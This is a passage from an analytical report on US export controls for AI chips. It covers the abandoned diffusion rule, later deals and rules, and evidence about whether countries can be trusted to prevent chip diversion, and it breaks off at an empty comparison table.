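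It is less clear whether the national allocation would have limited an American company that skipped this approval and applied for an ordinary license, and BIS never had to decide. One paragraph of the regulation gives companies with tier 1 headquarters a presumption of approval, apparently wherever they build. The next applies the allocation to any shipment bound for a tier 2 country. In its introduction to the rule, BIS tied the allocation to buyers headquartered outside tier 1, which would have left the American company without a cap.

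### Why BIS wanted a one-year gap

BIS reasoned that a developer needs a very large cluster of advanced chips to train a leading AI model. Earlier controls on China had restricted even small numbers of chips, because BIS believed that Chinese military and intelligence services could use them. For most other countries, BIS was concerned only about quantities large enough to train the most advanced models, so it could leave most ordinary purchases alone.

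BIS also held that any export of these chips or models carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is an approved company in an allied country with good export controls. That risk is a reason to build the largest clusters in as few places as possible. But BIS gave two reasons for allowing some exports. Companies abroad might find valuable uses for AI that American firms would miss, and American developers might need large clusters overseas to stay ahead and serve foreign customers.

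As a compromise, the rule let the technology spread with a delay. BIS estimated what size of cluster developers would need to train the largest models over the next three years, then set the rising limits for approved companies to allow clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". During that year, governments could study the risks of each new generation of models, and developers could work on safeguards, before other countries had the means to train something similar. Users in tier 2 would not have had to wait for the models themselves, because the rule put no new restrictions on access over the internet. A hospital in Poland could have used the best American model on the same day as a hospital in the United States.

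The rule had commercial aims as well as security ones. In BIS's announcement, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said it would keep the infrastructure for training leading models in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described it as essential not to "offshore" the technology and to have the world's AI run "on American rails". These goals help to explain why the rule required American companies to keep half their computing power at home. Germany was a low-risk place for a data center by BIS's own criteria, so the belief that every export adds some risk is only a weak reason to prefer Ohio to Frankfurt. Gibson Dunn found no precedent for such location limits in US export regulations, and compared them to the government's efforts to get chipmakers to build more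 factories in the United States.

There is still a good case for the design. If officials restrict only the countries they already suspect, smugglers can move to one that isn't on the list, as Chinese companies had done through their subsidiaries. A worldwide requirement removes that option, at least in principle. Quantity limits also limit the damage from misjudging a country. Suppose BIS had wrongly trusted a tier 2 government whose officials ignored smuggling. Under the old rules, there was no limit on how many chips could be smuggled through that country. Under the diffusion rule, companies without special approval could have bought at most 49,900 H100s in total on ordinary licenses over three years, or twice that if the government had persuaded Washington to raise the cap. Harithas reads the caps as an admission that the United States could not police every buyer and therefore tried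 to reduce the number of spare chips in circulation.

The national allocation was also a loose ceiling. Two approved Polish companies could together have owned 640,000 H100s by 2027, nearly 13 times the allocation, and American cloud companies could have added more. In effect, the allocation limited only buyers who had not passed a security review. A country could exceed it if its companies passed, which is a fairer test than whether Washington favors its government. The review was slow, however, and Harithas argues that tier 2 firms would have found it harder than large American cloud companies, which already had most of the necessary procedures. The location limits would not have forced a large shift either. Harithas cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters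 in tier 1 as a whole.

### Problems with the numbers

BIS explained how it set the rising limits for approved companies, but it gave no similar explanation for the 790 million TPP figure or for giving every country the same amount. The allocation came to about one H100 for every 750 people in Poland and one for every 29,000 in India. Malaysia, which Harithas says was on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, got no more than countries with hardly any data centers. An equal allocation is simple and avoids arguments over who deserves more. But it did not account for the risk of leaks in a country or its need for chips, so the limit was far too high to matter in some places and tight in others.

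The limits were also fixed in TPP while chips kept improving. Harithas converted them into equivalent numbers of newer Nvidia chips, and the small-order figures below for the B200 and GB300 use the same conversion rates.

| Limit | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| National allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 | 22,000 | 13,200 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 320,000 | 140,700 | 84,400 |

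If the Polish buyers had ordered GB300s instead, a university's order of 1,500 would have needed a license and used about 11 percent of the national allocation. The firm's order of 20,000 would have exceeded the allocation by itself.

By the rule's measure, 13,200 GB300s have the same computing power as 49,900 H100s, so Poland would have lost no computing power by buying the newer chips. It would probably have gained, since fewer chips have to exchange less data with one another. The allocation was also large by earlier standards. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 A100s, an older and much slower chip. But Poland's computing power would have shrunk relative to that of everyone without a limit. Harithas cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, and estimates that by 2027 the national allocation would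 have been equal to about 6,400 of that year's chips.

BIS's schedule gives a better idea of how far a country might have fallen behind. If the limits for approved companies trailed the frontier by 12 months, BIS must have expected the largest training clusters to have the power of about 120,000 H100s in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026. A country that relied on its national allocation could have built a cluster about 40 percent as large as the leading one at the start of 2025, but only 16 percent as large a year later. The one-year gap applied only to approved companies, and for everybody else in tier 2 the gap would have kept growing until BIS changed the allocations. BIS promised to review them every year but set none beyond 2027.

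However, the allocation was large enough for a tier 2 country to train what the rule itself defined as an advanced model. If one Polish firm had put all 49,900 H100s in a single cluster, it would have needed about 23 days at full rated speed to carry out 10^26 operations. Real training runs are less efficient, so two months is more realistic. BIS could have attached conditions to the firm's license, but the quantity limit alone would not have stopped such a run. BIS used a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations to control models and a moving estimate of the frontier to control clusters, and the two did not match.

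A tier 2 developer whose clusters were a year behind might have been less than a year behind in model capability if it had good algorithms, or much further behind if it had poor ones. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for model capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Elsewhere in the rule, it observed that private algorithmic advances had let developers of closed models get more out of the same computing power.

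The small-order exception was probably where the rule was most vulnerable to smuggling. It limited how much each buyer could order but not the number of buyers, and small orders did not count toward the national total. Thirty separate companies in one country could each have bought 1,700 H100s in a year, a total of 51,000, which is more than the country's allocation for all three years. BIS tried to prevent this by making subsidiaries share a limit, excluding distributors and requiring notices. Thirty new trading companies ordering at once would have attracted attention, but someone would still have had to find out who owned them, and the exception existed so that BIS would not have to review such orders one by one.

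These limits were never applied. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. No country used up an allocation, and there is no way to tell from experience whether buyers would have applied for approval, split their orders or gone without.

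## How does the United States classify countries now?

The United States now classifies countries for AI chips mainly through its older country groups, with separate treatment for a few countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has named individually. It also considers who owns the buyer and, since November 2026, who rents the machines. This arrangement built up over eighteen months from announcements, bilateral deals, guidance and several rules, and nobody designed it as a whole.

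In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement but had none ready. Exporters went back to the earlier requirements, under which a seller needed a license for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. But the text of the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, and some of it restated older BIS guidance. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear until November 2026 whether those parts still applied.

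On the day of the announcement, BIS also warned that a seller might need a license if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for a Chinese firm, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover other uses, and renting out computing power still did not count as an export, so a Chinese firm could legally rent thousands of chips abroad to build an ordinary chatbot.

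### Deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Two days later, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, far larger than any data center then running. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build it, and American companies would help run it. The Emirates promised to align its security regulations with American ones, prevent diversion, and build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. The governments published only an outline of the agreement. According to press reports, a preliminary text provided for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates.

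The chips did not follow immediately, because the Emirates was still in D:4 and each supplier still needed a license. Microsoft received licenses in September 2025 for its own data centers in the country. In November the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time. It gave the same permission to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, in the week Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with Washington. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

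These are large quantities by the standards of the diffusion rule, which BIS had just abandoned. At the conversion rate used for the rule's limits, 35,000 GB300s come to about 2.1 billion TPP, or 132,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times what the rule would have allocated to the entire UAE for 2025 through 2027. G42 could have exceeded the national allocation by becoming an approved company, but even then it could not have owned that many chips until the second quarter of 2026.

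Unlike a formula, a deal of this kind lets Washington fit the conditions to one buyer and release the chips in stages, which can limit the harm from a mistake. But other governments cannot look up the requirements for getting the same terms, as they could with a regulation. The Emirati promise to match its own data centers with American ones is part of what the country pays for the chips, and has no bearing on whether chips in Abu Dhabi will stay there. A country with less money could be just as safe a place for them.

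### Case-by-case review for China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

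The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. The memory limit accounts for this difference, which TPP does not measure. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies, and Nvidia's B200 does not.

An applicant has to show a good deal more than the speed of the chip:

- It must be on sale in the United States, and the exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
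- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chip's specifications.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

Only the second condition limits quantity, and that limit rises with U.S. sales. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to customers in the United States, it could ship up to 100,000 to China. That is about twice the number of H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed Poland to buy on ordinary licenses over three years. BIS reviews applications case by case and could refuse all of them. But it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal.

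The change covers only exports that leave from the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first and are subject to a 25 percent duty, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. The government gets its share through this route because the 2018 export control law forbids fees on license applications, but the government can collect a duty when the chips come in.

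BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. Officials will consider a Chinese company's application to buy H200s for a data center in Shanghai on its merits, but they will normally refuse if the chips are for the same company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. This is hard to explain on security grounds, because German officials are more likely than Chinese ones to help Americans find out what the chips are doing. It makes more sense if the purpose was to allow one kind of sale, in which American officials could test, count and tax the chips as they passed through the United States.

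The policy also split the arms-embargoed countries, which the diffusion rule had treated alike. Russia, Iran and the others still face a presumption of denial for every chip, while China, the main target of the controls, has a way to obtain some chips.

### The March 2026 draft

In early 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft that would have dropped country rankings almost entirely. It graded purchases by cluster size, with thresholds at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips would have faced the lightest requirements. According to press reports in March, countries hosting clusters of 200,000 or more might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. The department withdrew the draft within days of those reports.

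The draft would have treated some buyers more strictly than they are treated today and others more lightly. A German company that wants 60,000 chips faces no country-based license requirement today, but the draft would have put it in the second-lowest grade of a worldwide system, alongside a Saudi company ordering the same number. A Malaysian company that wants 500 chips needs a license today, but would have received the lightest treatment under the draft.

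Officials can measure a cluster's size more easily than a government's reliability, and a system based on size limits the damage from any one mistake. But a smuggler can split a large order among several small buyers, which was also the weak point of the diffusion rule's exception for small orders. The draft would also have again required companies in Germany and Japan to get American permission for large purchases, which was what allies had disliked most about the diffusion rule. The investment condition resembled the Emirati deal more than any test of whether chips would be diverted.

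### Chinese companies outside China

On May 31, 2026, BIS had to settle whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia still needed a license to receive advanced chips. BIS's own handling of the diffusion rule had created the question.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, required a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. In January 2025 the diffusion rule folded this restriction, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. A Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of one of these companies could therefore argue that the old restriction had lapsed along with the new one, because Malaysia was not then a country to which chip exports needed a license.

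BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) rejected this argument. The restriction on Chinese subsidiaries predated the diffusion rule, so BIS had never meant to stop enforcing it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) likewise reads the decision not to enforce as applying only to sales that did not involve these subsidiaries. BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

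The legal answer was probably always correct, but BIS took a year to state it publicly. A seller in Singapore would have trouble looking up a requirement that rests on a press release and an unenforced regulation, and a buyer could easily dispute it. The guidance also covered only companies that receive chips, so a Chinese firm that could not buy chips for its Malaysian subsidiary could still rent them from a nearby data center.

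### The five named countries

The November 2026 rule closed much of that gap and changed the country list. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that this form lets the Commerce Department skip much of the normal process. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still revise the rule.

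The rule put the license requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 back into law and added one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An earlier draft, which became public in July 2025, would have required licenses for Malaysia and Thailand, but BIS never issued it. Johnson notes that the November rule came while American policymakers were examining Megaspeed, a company with a reported $12 billion in Nvidia chip deals, over suspicions that some of the chips had gone to China.

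The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the risk of diversion through these countries "higher-than-normal" in the summary of the rule and "unacceptable" a few pages later. These are different standards. If the average country has a normal level of risk, a large share of the world must be above it, whereas calling a risk unacceptable implies that officials have decided how much diversion they will tolerate. A government that wants to get off the list, or stay off it, would need to know which standard applies.

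Membership of the list has little to do with alliances. The United States designated Thailand and Brazil as major non-NATO allies years ago, and Singapore is in A:6. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore has answered by calling itself a "trusted international business hub".

The restriction depends on the chips' destination, so BIS calls it a destination-based requirement. A Singaporean company operating in Tokyo can therefore buy chips on the same terms as a Japanese one. Under the diffusion rule, by contrast, a Polish company remained a tier 2 buyer even when it operated in Frankfurt.

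American companies are exempt from the license requirement in all five countries if the supplier reports the transaction. The exemption applies to the company that receives or uses the chips, or to its ultimate parent, and does not extend to companies from allied countries. If an American cloud company and a Japanese one both want to build in Johor, in southern Malaysia, the American company's supplier files a report, while the Japanese company's supplier has to apply for a license and wait. The diffusion rule had given companies from all the tier 1 countries some advantages over the rest, but its successor reserves the main one for American companies. There is a real security reason for the difference, because BIS can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a Japanese one. The difference also gives American cloud companies a head start over their Japanese and European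 competitors in some of the fastest-growing data center markets.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting only the national security adviser. The State Department does not have to be involved, even though it has to deal with the governments concerned.

Being on the list also affects a country's chip designers. Many designers pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, unless BIS has approved the designer or other evidence shows that they are not. This is meant to stop front companies from ordering AI chips under another description. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption if the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. A Singaporean firm that designs ordinary processors may therefore find it harder to get them made.

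### Data centers with Chinese customers

The other main part of the rule applies everywhere, including Germany and Japan. It requires a license to supply data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The limit is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

The threshold is low. Under the diffusion rule, a Polish university could have bought more than twice as many H100s in a year without a license. A cluster of 760 H100s is also far too small to train a leading model in a useful time, but BIS says it wants to control the computing power used to run advanced models as well as to train them. Once a model is trained, an army can keep using it to find software flaws or analyze intelligence.

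The rule counts linked data centers together to stop operators from dividing a large customer among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance their work as one. For example, an operator with three linked sites in Norway might rent 300 H100s at each to a firm in Shenzhen. Each site would be well below the limit, but together they would supply 14.2 million TPP, so suppliers would need a license.

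On the same description, the Shenzhen firm could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay under the limit at all of them. It could not easily train one large model on 7,000 chips spread across unlinked sites, because training requires constant communication between the chips. It could easily run existing models, since each site can answer its own users' requests. The rule therefore restricts training more than it restricts running models, which BIS also wants to control.

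The requirement still applies if the current holder of the chips takes on the Chinese customer later, even if that holder had no part in the original sale. It also applies to chips built into a foreign product. American export rules often exempt foreign-made items with only a small share of American parts, but according to Morrison Foerster, this control has no such exemption.

Data centers that already had such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The text of the rule gives the 90 days only to these data centers, although Johnson applies them to companies with pending chip sales. For new shipments, the requirements began on November 19, apart from the allowance for goods already in transit.

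Ninety days is not long for an operator to establish who ultimately owns each customer, apply, and receive a decision. However the courts might rule on BIS's authority over rentals that began before the rule, the deadline carries a practical threat, because a data center that cannot buy next year's chips will soon lose its customers.

With this rule, a Chinese technology company that wants advanced chips faces a different test for each way of getting them.

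| What the company does | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|
| Buys H200s from the United States for use in China | Case by case, if the conditions are met |
| Buys more powerful chips for use in China | Refusal expected |
| Buys H200s for its subsidiary in Germany | Refusal expected |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP from a German data center | Case by case, when the data center's supplier applies |
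| Rents less than that | No license on account of the rental |

The rules treat owning chips abroad most strictly. Preferring rental to ownership makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a tenant whose conduct looks suspicious, while a parent company can order a subsidiary that owns its chips to move them. No similar reason explains why the rules favor chips inside China over chips in Germany.

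### Consequences for governments

Earlier rules mostly punished companies. The November rule also puts pressure on governments that "tolerate evasion". These governments could face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system, and new license requirements for advanced chips. Individuals and companies involved in the evasion could be temporarily banned from exporting or added to the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that need a license for items they could otherwise receive without one.

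A lower status could limit a country's access to more than AI chips. Groups A:5 and A:6 also determine who can use license exceptions for many other goods, such as aircraft parts and electronics. If BIS moved Taiwan or Israel out of A:6 because of smuggled chips, buyers with no connection to AI would have more paperwork and longer waits. Import restrictions would affect even more businesses, such as exporters of furniture or palm oil.

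Such threats give governments a reason to inspect data centers they might otherwise leave alone. The threats work best when governments know what they have to do, but BIS doesn't specify in its summary how much evasion counts as tolerance. A country with active customs officers may also uncover more smuggling than one that doesn't look for it, so if BIS judges governments by the number of cases found, it will discourage them from looking.

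BIS had not amended the rule or named a sixth country by early December 2026. On December 3, *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) still described the rule as BIS had announced it.

### The categories in December 2026

BIS has not published a single table of how it treats each country for AI chips. The table below is reconstructed from the rules in force and the country groups, and covers chips at least as powerful as the H100. The first five rows assume a local buyer with no parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

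| Destination or buyer | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in A:5 or A:6, except the two singled out below | Germany, Japan, Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Taiwan | No license on account of the country |
| Countries in no group of concern | Chile, Kenya | The same |
| The United Arab Emirates, in A:5 since July 2026 | | License for certain chips, unless the buyer and every end user are on the approved list |
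| Named diversion risks | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License, except for American companies if the supplier reports the sale |
| Other countries in D:1 or D:4 | Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait | License |
| China and Macau | | License; case-by-case review up to the level of the H200, otherwise refusal expected |
| Other arms-embargoed countries (D:5) | Russia, Iran, North Korea | License, with refusal expected |
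| Companies from D:5 countries or Macau, anywhere else | A Chinese subsidiary in Germany | License, with refusal expected |
| Data centers anywhere with more than 12 million TPP for such companies | | License, with case-by-case review |

Poland and Switzerland gained most from the end of the diffusion rule. Both were in tier 2, and both are in Country Group A:5, one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's groups of partner countries. A Polish firm that wanted 60,000 H100s would have needed more than Poland's whole allocation in 2025. It can now order them on the same terms as a German firm, and its supplier has to ask only who owns the firm and who will rent the machines.

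India is in the same position because of decisions made long before AI chip exports were restricted. According to BIS's *U.S.-India Bilateral*, the agency removed India from D:2, D:3 and D:4, the groups for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns, after the two governments reached an understanding in November 2010. India then entered A:5 in 2018, which Export Compliance Training Institute's *India is Movin’ on Up* reports also removed one of the national security license requirements on a large number of goods. Neither change involved a judgment about Indian data centers, but together they leave India with no national limit on AI chips.

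The Gulf states fall into two categories. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are still in D:4, so their buyers need licenses. Humain's approval for 35,000 GB300s applies only to that company. The Emirates ranks higher than these five, but its companies depend on the approved list. The exemption for American buyers covers only Malaysia and four other named countries, so an American cloud company can install chips in Malaysia after a report but needs a license to install them in Saudi Arabia.

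The second row of the table shows the largest change from the diffusion rule. In 2025 BIS proposed to restrict every country it had not chosen to trust, but it now restricts only those it has chosen to distrust, so a country that nobody has examined faces no restrictions. Kenya, for example, has the same access as Germany, although no one has compared their customs services. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand were also in the second row until November 2026.

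This approach spares most of the world paperwork, and it is probably right for most countries, which buy few advanced chips. But it brings back the problem that the diffusion rule was supposed to solve, since smugglers can move to a country that is not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can quickly add that country, but the list will usually lag behind the smugglers because officials need some evidence of leakage before they act. The license requirement for data centers with Chinese customers is less vulnerable to this problem because it applies everywhere from the start.

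### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

Two other American initiatives seem to sort countries into friends and others. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to make the supply of minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure less dependent on China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

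The declaration is a political statement and creates no right to buy chips. BIS's rules do not make membership a condition for a license exception, and members receive every level of treatment except a presumption of denial. Exports to Japan and India need no license on account of the destination country, the Emirates has its approved list, and exports to Qatar need licenses. Singapore signed at the start, and eleven months later BIS named it as a diversion risk.

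Membership may still help a government make its case. The Emirates joined in January and entered A:5 in July, although BIS gave other reasons for the promotion. A supply-chain partnership and a list of safe destinations also need different members, because a country can be valuable for refining minerals or making chipmaking equipment even if it is poor at catching smugglers at its ports.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which helps groups of American companies sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centers, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order requires every package to comply with export controls, so even a selected group that sells one to an Indonesian company must still apply to BIS for permission to ship the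 chips.

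## What evidence shows that a government can be trusted with advanced chips?

Officials may call a government "trusted" because it intends to stop chip diversion, because it is able to, or because smugglers have put too little pressure on its territory to test its intent and ability. One of these can be true without the others. Customs officers may want to stop smuggled servers but be unable to recognize one, and a country with hardly any export controls may leak nothing because no chips pass through it.

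Suppose smugglers try to move 10,000 chips a year through a busy port that stops 80 percent of them, and 500 through a quiet country that stops 20 percent. The port leaks 2,000 chips and the quiet country 400. An agency that wants to limit leaks has good reason to be stricter with the port, even though the port's government is better at stopping smugglers. Disputes over who deserves trust often confuse how many chips leak through a place with how well its government enforces the rules.

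### The official reasons

BIS's two criteria for tier 1 in 2025 were a government's measures against diversion and whether its companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only the first has much to do with whether chips leak. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes the rule's exceptions similarly, as covering transactions that BIS considered low-risk or that would advance American interests in some other way, including technological leadership. So a country could get easy access without being an especially safe place for chips. Gibson Dunn thought the common factor among tier 2 countries was the U.S. government's belief that they had not yet adopted controls on AI chips and computing power like those of tier 1.

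In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security justified its list of five countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". That phrase mostly describes the smuggling pressure on these countries. It does not show whether their governments oppose smuggling or how well they police it.

BIS published no data or scoring method for the 2025 list, and it introduced the 2026 list without smuggling figures or a method. Officials may have classified evidence, and they have a reason to keep it secret: if they disclosed the smuggling routes they know about, smugglers could infer which routes remain undetected. But that is a poor reason to withhold the criteria, which BIS has published before.

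The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (2007) proposed a list of "destinations of diversion concern" based on five criteria. One was the volume of goods in transit, which measured the pressure on a country's controls. Two others, inadequate export controls and a demonstrated inability to control diversion, measured the government's ability to stop it. Another was whether the government was unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept shipments. The last was that the government was "not directly involved" in diversion, presumably because a government that took part in smuggling belonged on a harsher list.

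BIS never adopted the list. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) says BIS didn't need to, because the countries it had in mind set up control systems. The United Arab Emirates, widely seen as a likely target, passed an export control law later in 2007. But in March, before the law passed, Export Law Blog relayed a *Financial Times* report that a BIS official had told colleagues the Emirates would not be on the list. The threat of being listed may have prompted the law, or the Emirates may have already persuaded BIS to leave it off. Either way, governments in 2007 could see what BIS wanted them to fix, whereas Malaysia's government cannot tell from the 2026 rule whether it should hire customs officers, change its laws or turn away Chinese tenants.

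The current administration also offers rewards. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, quotes the 2025 National Security Strategy as offering better commercial treatment and technology sharing to countries that take more responsibility for regional security and "align their export controls with ours". An ally could meet the security condition through military spending, such as buying more warships.

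### How the Peddling Peril Index scores countries

The *Peddling Peril Index*, which ranks the trade controls of 200 countries and territories, is the fullest public evidence of governments' ability to control trade. It is produced by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons. The 2023/2024 edition uses 104 indicators in five categories, for a maximum of 1,300 points. Enforcement and the ability to stop the financing of weapons programs are worth up to 400 points each, legislation and the ability to monitor trade up to 200 each, and international commitments up to 100.

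The researchers give most indicators 5, 10 or 15 raw points, depending on how important they consider each one, then scale the total under each heading up to its maximum. Enforcement has 215 raw points, so Interpol membership, worth 10 raw points, adds about 19 points to the final score. A free public register of company owners is also worth 10 raw points but adds about 30, because the financing heading has only 135 raw points. Some indicators, such as involvement in violations of sanctions on North Korea, subtract points. Experts can adjust a score they think is wrong.

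Here are the results for the five countries compared later in this section, with Germany, China and Russia for reference.

| Country | Rank | Commitments (of 100) | Legislation (of 200) | Monitoring (of 200) | Financing (of 400) | Enforcement (of 400) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 70 | 192 | 166 | 265 | 348 | 1,041 |
| Germany | 11 | 96 | 198 | 156 | 244 | 332 | 1,026 |
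| United Arab Emirates | 36 | 59 | 200 | 166 | 163 | 312 | 898 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 43 | 198 | 145 | 190 | 305 | 881 |
| Poland | 42 | 89 | 196 | 157 | 102 | 298 | 842 |
| Taiwan | 62 | 33 | 199 | 104 | 223 | 174 | 734 |
| China | 94 | 57 | 197 | 162 | 105 | 58 | 578 |
| Russia | 123 | 78 | 188 | 155 | 148 | −105 | 464 |

The ranking partly matches the tier 1 list of 2025. All 18 tier 1 partners except Taiwan are in the index's top 28. But so are ten tier 2 countries: Singapore, Latvia, the Czech Republic, Portugal, Austria, Estonia, Malta, Slovenia, Lithuania and Slovakia. Singapore outscored 15 of the 18 partners. Good controls may have been nearly a requirement for tier 1, but they were not sufficient.

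Poland's low rank comes almost entirely from the financing heading. Without it, Poland would have 740 points out of 900, just behind Spain with 755 and Norway with 756, which were both in tier 1. Weak controls on banks matter because smugglers have to pay for chips, but for a reader concerned mainly with customs and export licensing, there is little difference between Poland and Spain.

The index has serious limits as a guide to AI chips. Its data are from 2022 and 2023, and it mainly covers nuclear and other weapons-related goods. The researchers relied on public information, much of it reported by governments to the United Nations or to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They sometimes used a substitute when they could not find the information they wanted. For example, they looked at whether taxpayers can voluntarily correct their returns instead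 of whether companies can voluntarily report illegal exports. The enforcement score is based largely on legal powers, treaties, training and corruption ratings, so a country can score well without bringing many cases to court.

The index also measures pressure only indirectly. It sorts countries into three groups of its own, including one for places that goods are likely to pass through on their way elsewhere. Singapore, Malaysia, the Emirates, Thailand and Indonesia are in that group. Singapore's high score therefore doesn't contradict BIS's claim that the country faces an unusual risk of diversion. Albright and colleagues themselves warn that smugglers have also exploited countries with well-developed controls since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

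### What other evidence can prove

An export control law gives officials the power to stop a shipment, but it is a poor guide to whether they use that power, as China's scores of 197 points for legislation and 58 for enforcement suggest. The law also has to cover the right goods and destinations. A country may have complete controls on nuclear equipment and none on sending Nvidia servers to Shanghai. Singapore's government has said that it enforces multilateral controls but is not legally obliged to enforce another country's unilateral ones. Most American restrictions on AI chips are unilateral. For chips, a useful test of matching laws would be whether local officials could lawfully stop a particular server bound for a particular Chinese buyer.

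Membership of international control regimes is limited evidence that a government can be trusted with advanced chips. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the controls agreed in these regimes are not aimed at particular countries and rest on shared reasons such as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A government can therefore honor every commitment and still see no reason to keep commercial AI chips from China. In one index, Russia scores 78 for international commitments, ahead of Singapore at 70. Taiwan scores only 33, but the index marks it as difficult to rank because many treaties and organizations exclude it, since most governments don't recognize it as a state.

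Close intelligence ties let Washington quickly pass a partner the name of a suspicious buyer and expect it to act. They show that the partner can keep secrets, but its customs service may still be poor. They can also distort the evidence, because American officials are likely to hear about more smuggling in countries whose intelligence services tell them about it. A cooperative country may therefore look worse than one that shares nothing.

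Chinese ownership is good evidence about a company but weak evidence about the country where it operates. If a trading firm in Kuala Lumpur belongs to a Chinese server maker, its chips have an obvious route to China. But almost every large economy, including Germany, has Chinese subsidiaries, and the headquarters test already covers them directly. Trade figures can also mislead. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18 percent of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent there, because many international companies handle their invoices in Singapore.

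Government assurances are formal promises about security, re-export and use. By themselves they show only what a government is willing to put in writing, but they become better evidence if the government would lose something by breaking them and the other side can check whether they are kept. Albright and colleagues describe how, when a German company applies for a license to export certain nuclear-related goods to the Emirates, the Emirati licensing agency reviews the buyer's declaration before Germany decides. German officials can see over the years whether those reviews catch anything, but they have no comparable way to check a general promise to prevent diversion. Malaysia agreed to cooperate on American export controls in an October 2025 trade agreement, and BIS still named it as a diversion risk thirteen months later.

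### Five governments compared

No government does equally well on intent, ability and pressure.

| Country | Signs of intent | Signs of ability | Pressure | Tier in 2025 | Treatment for local buyers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
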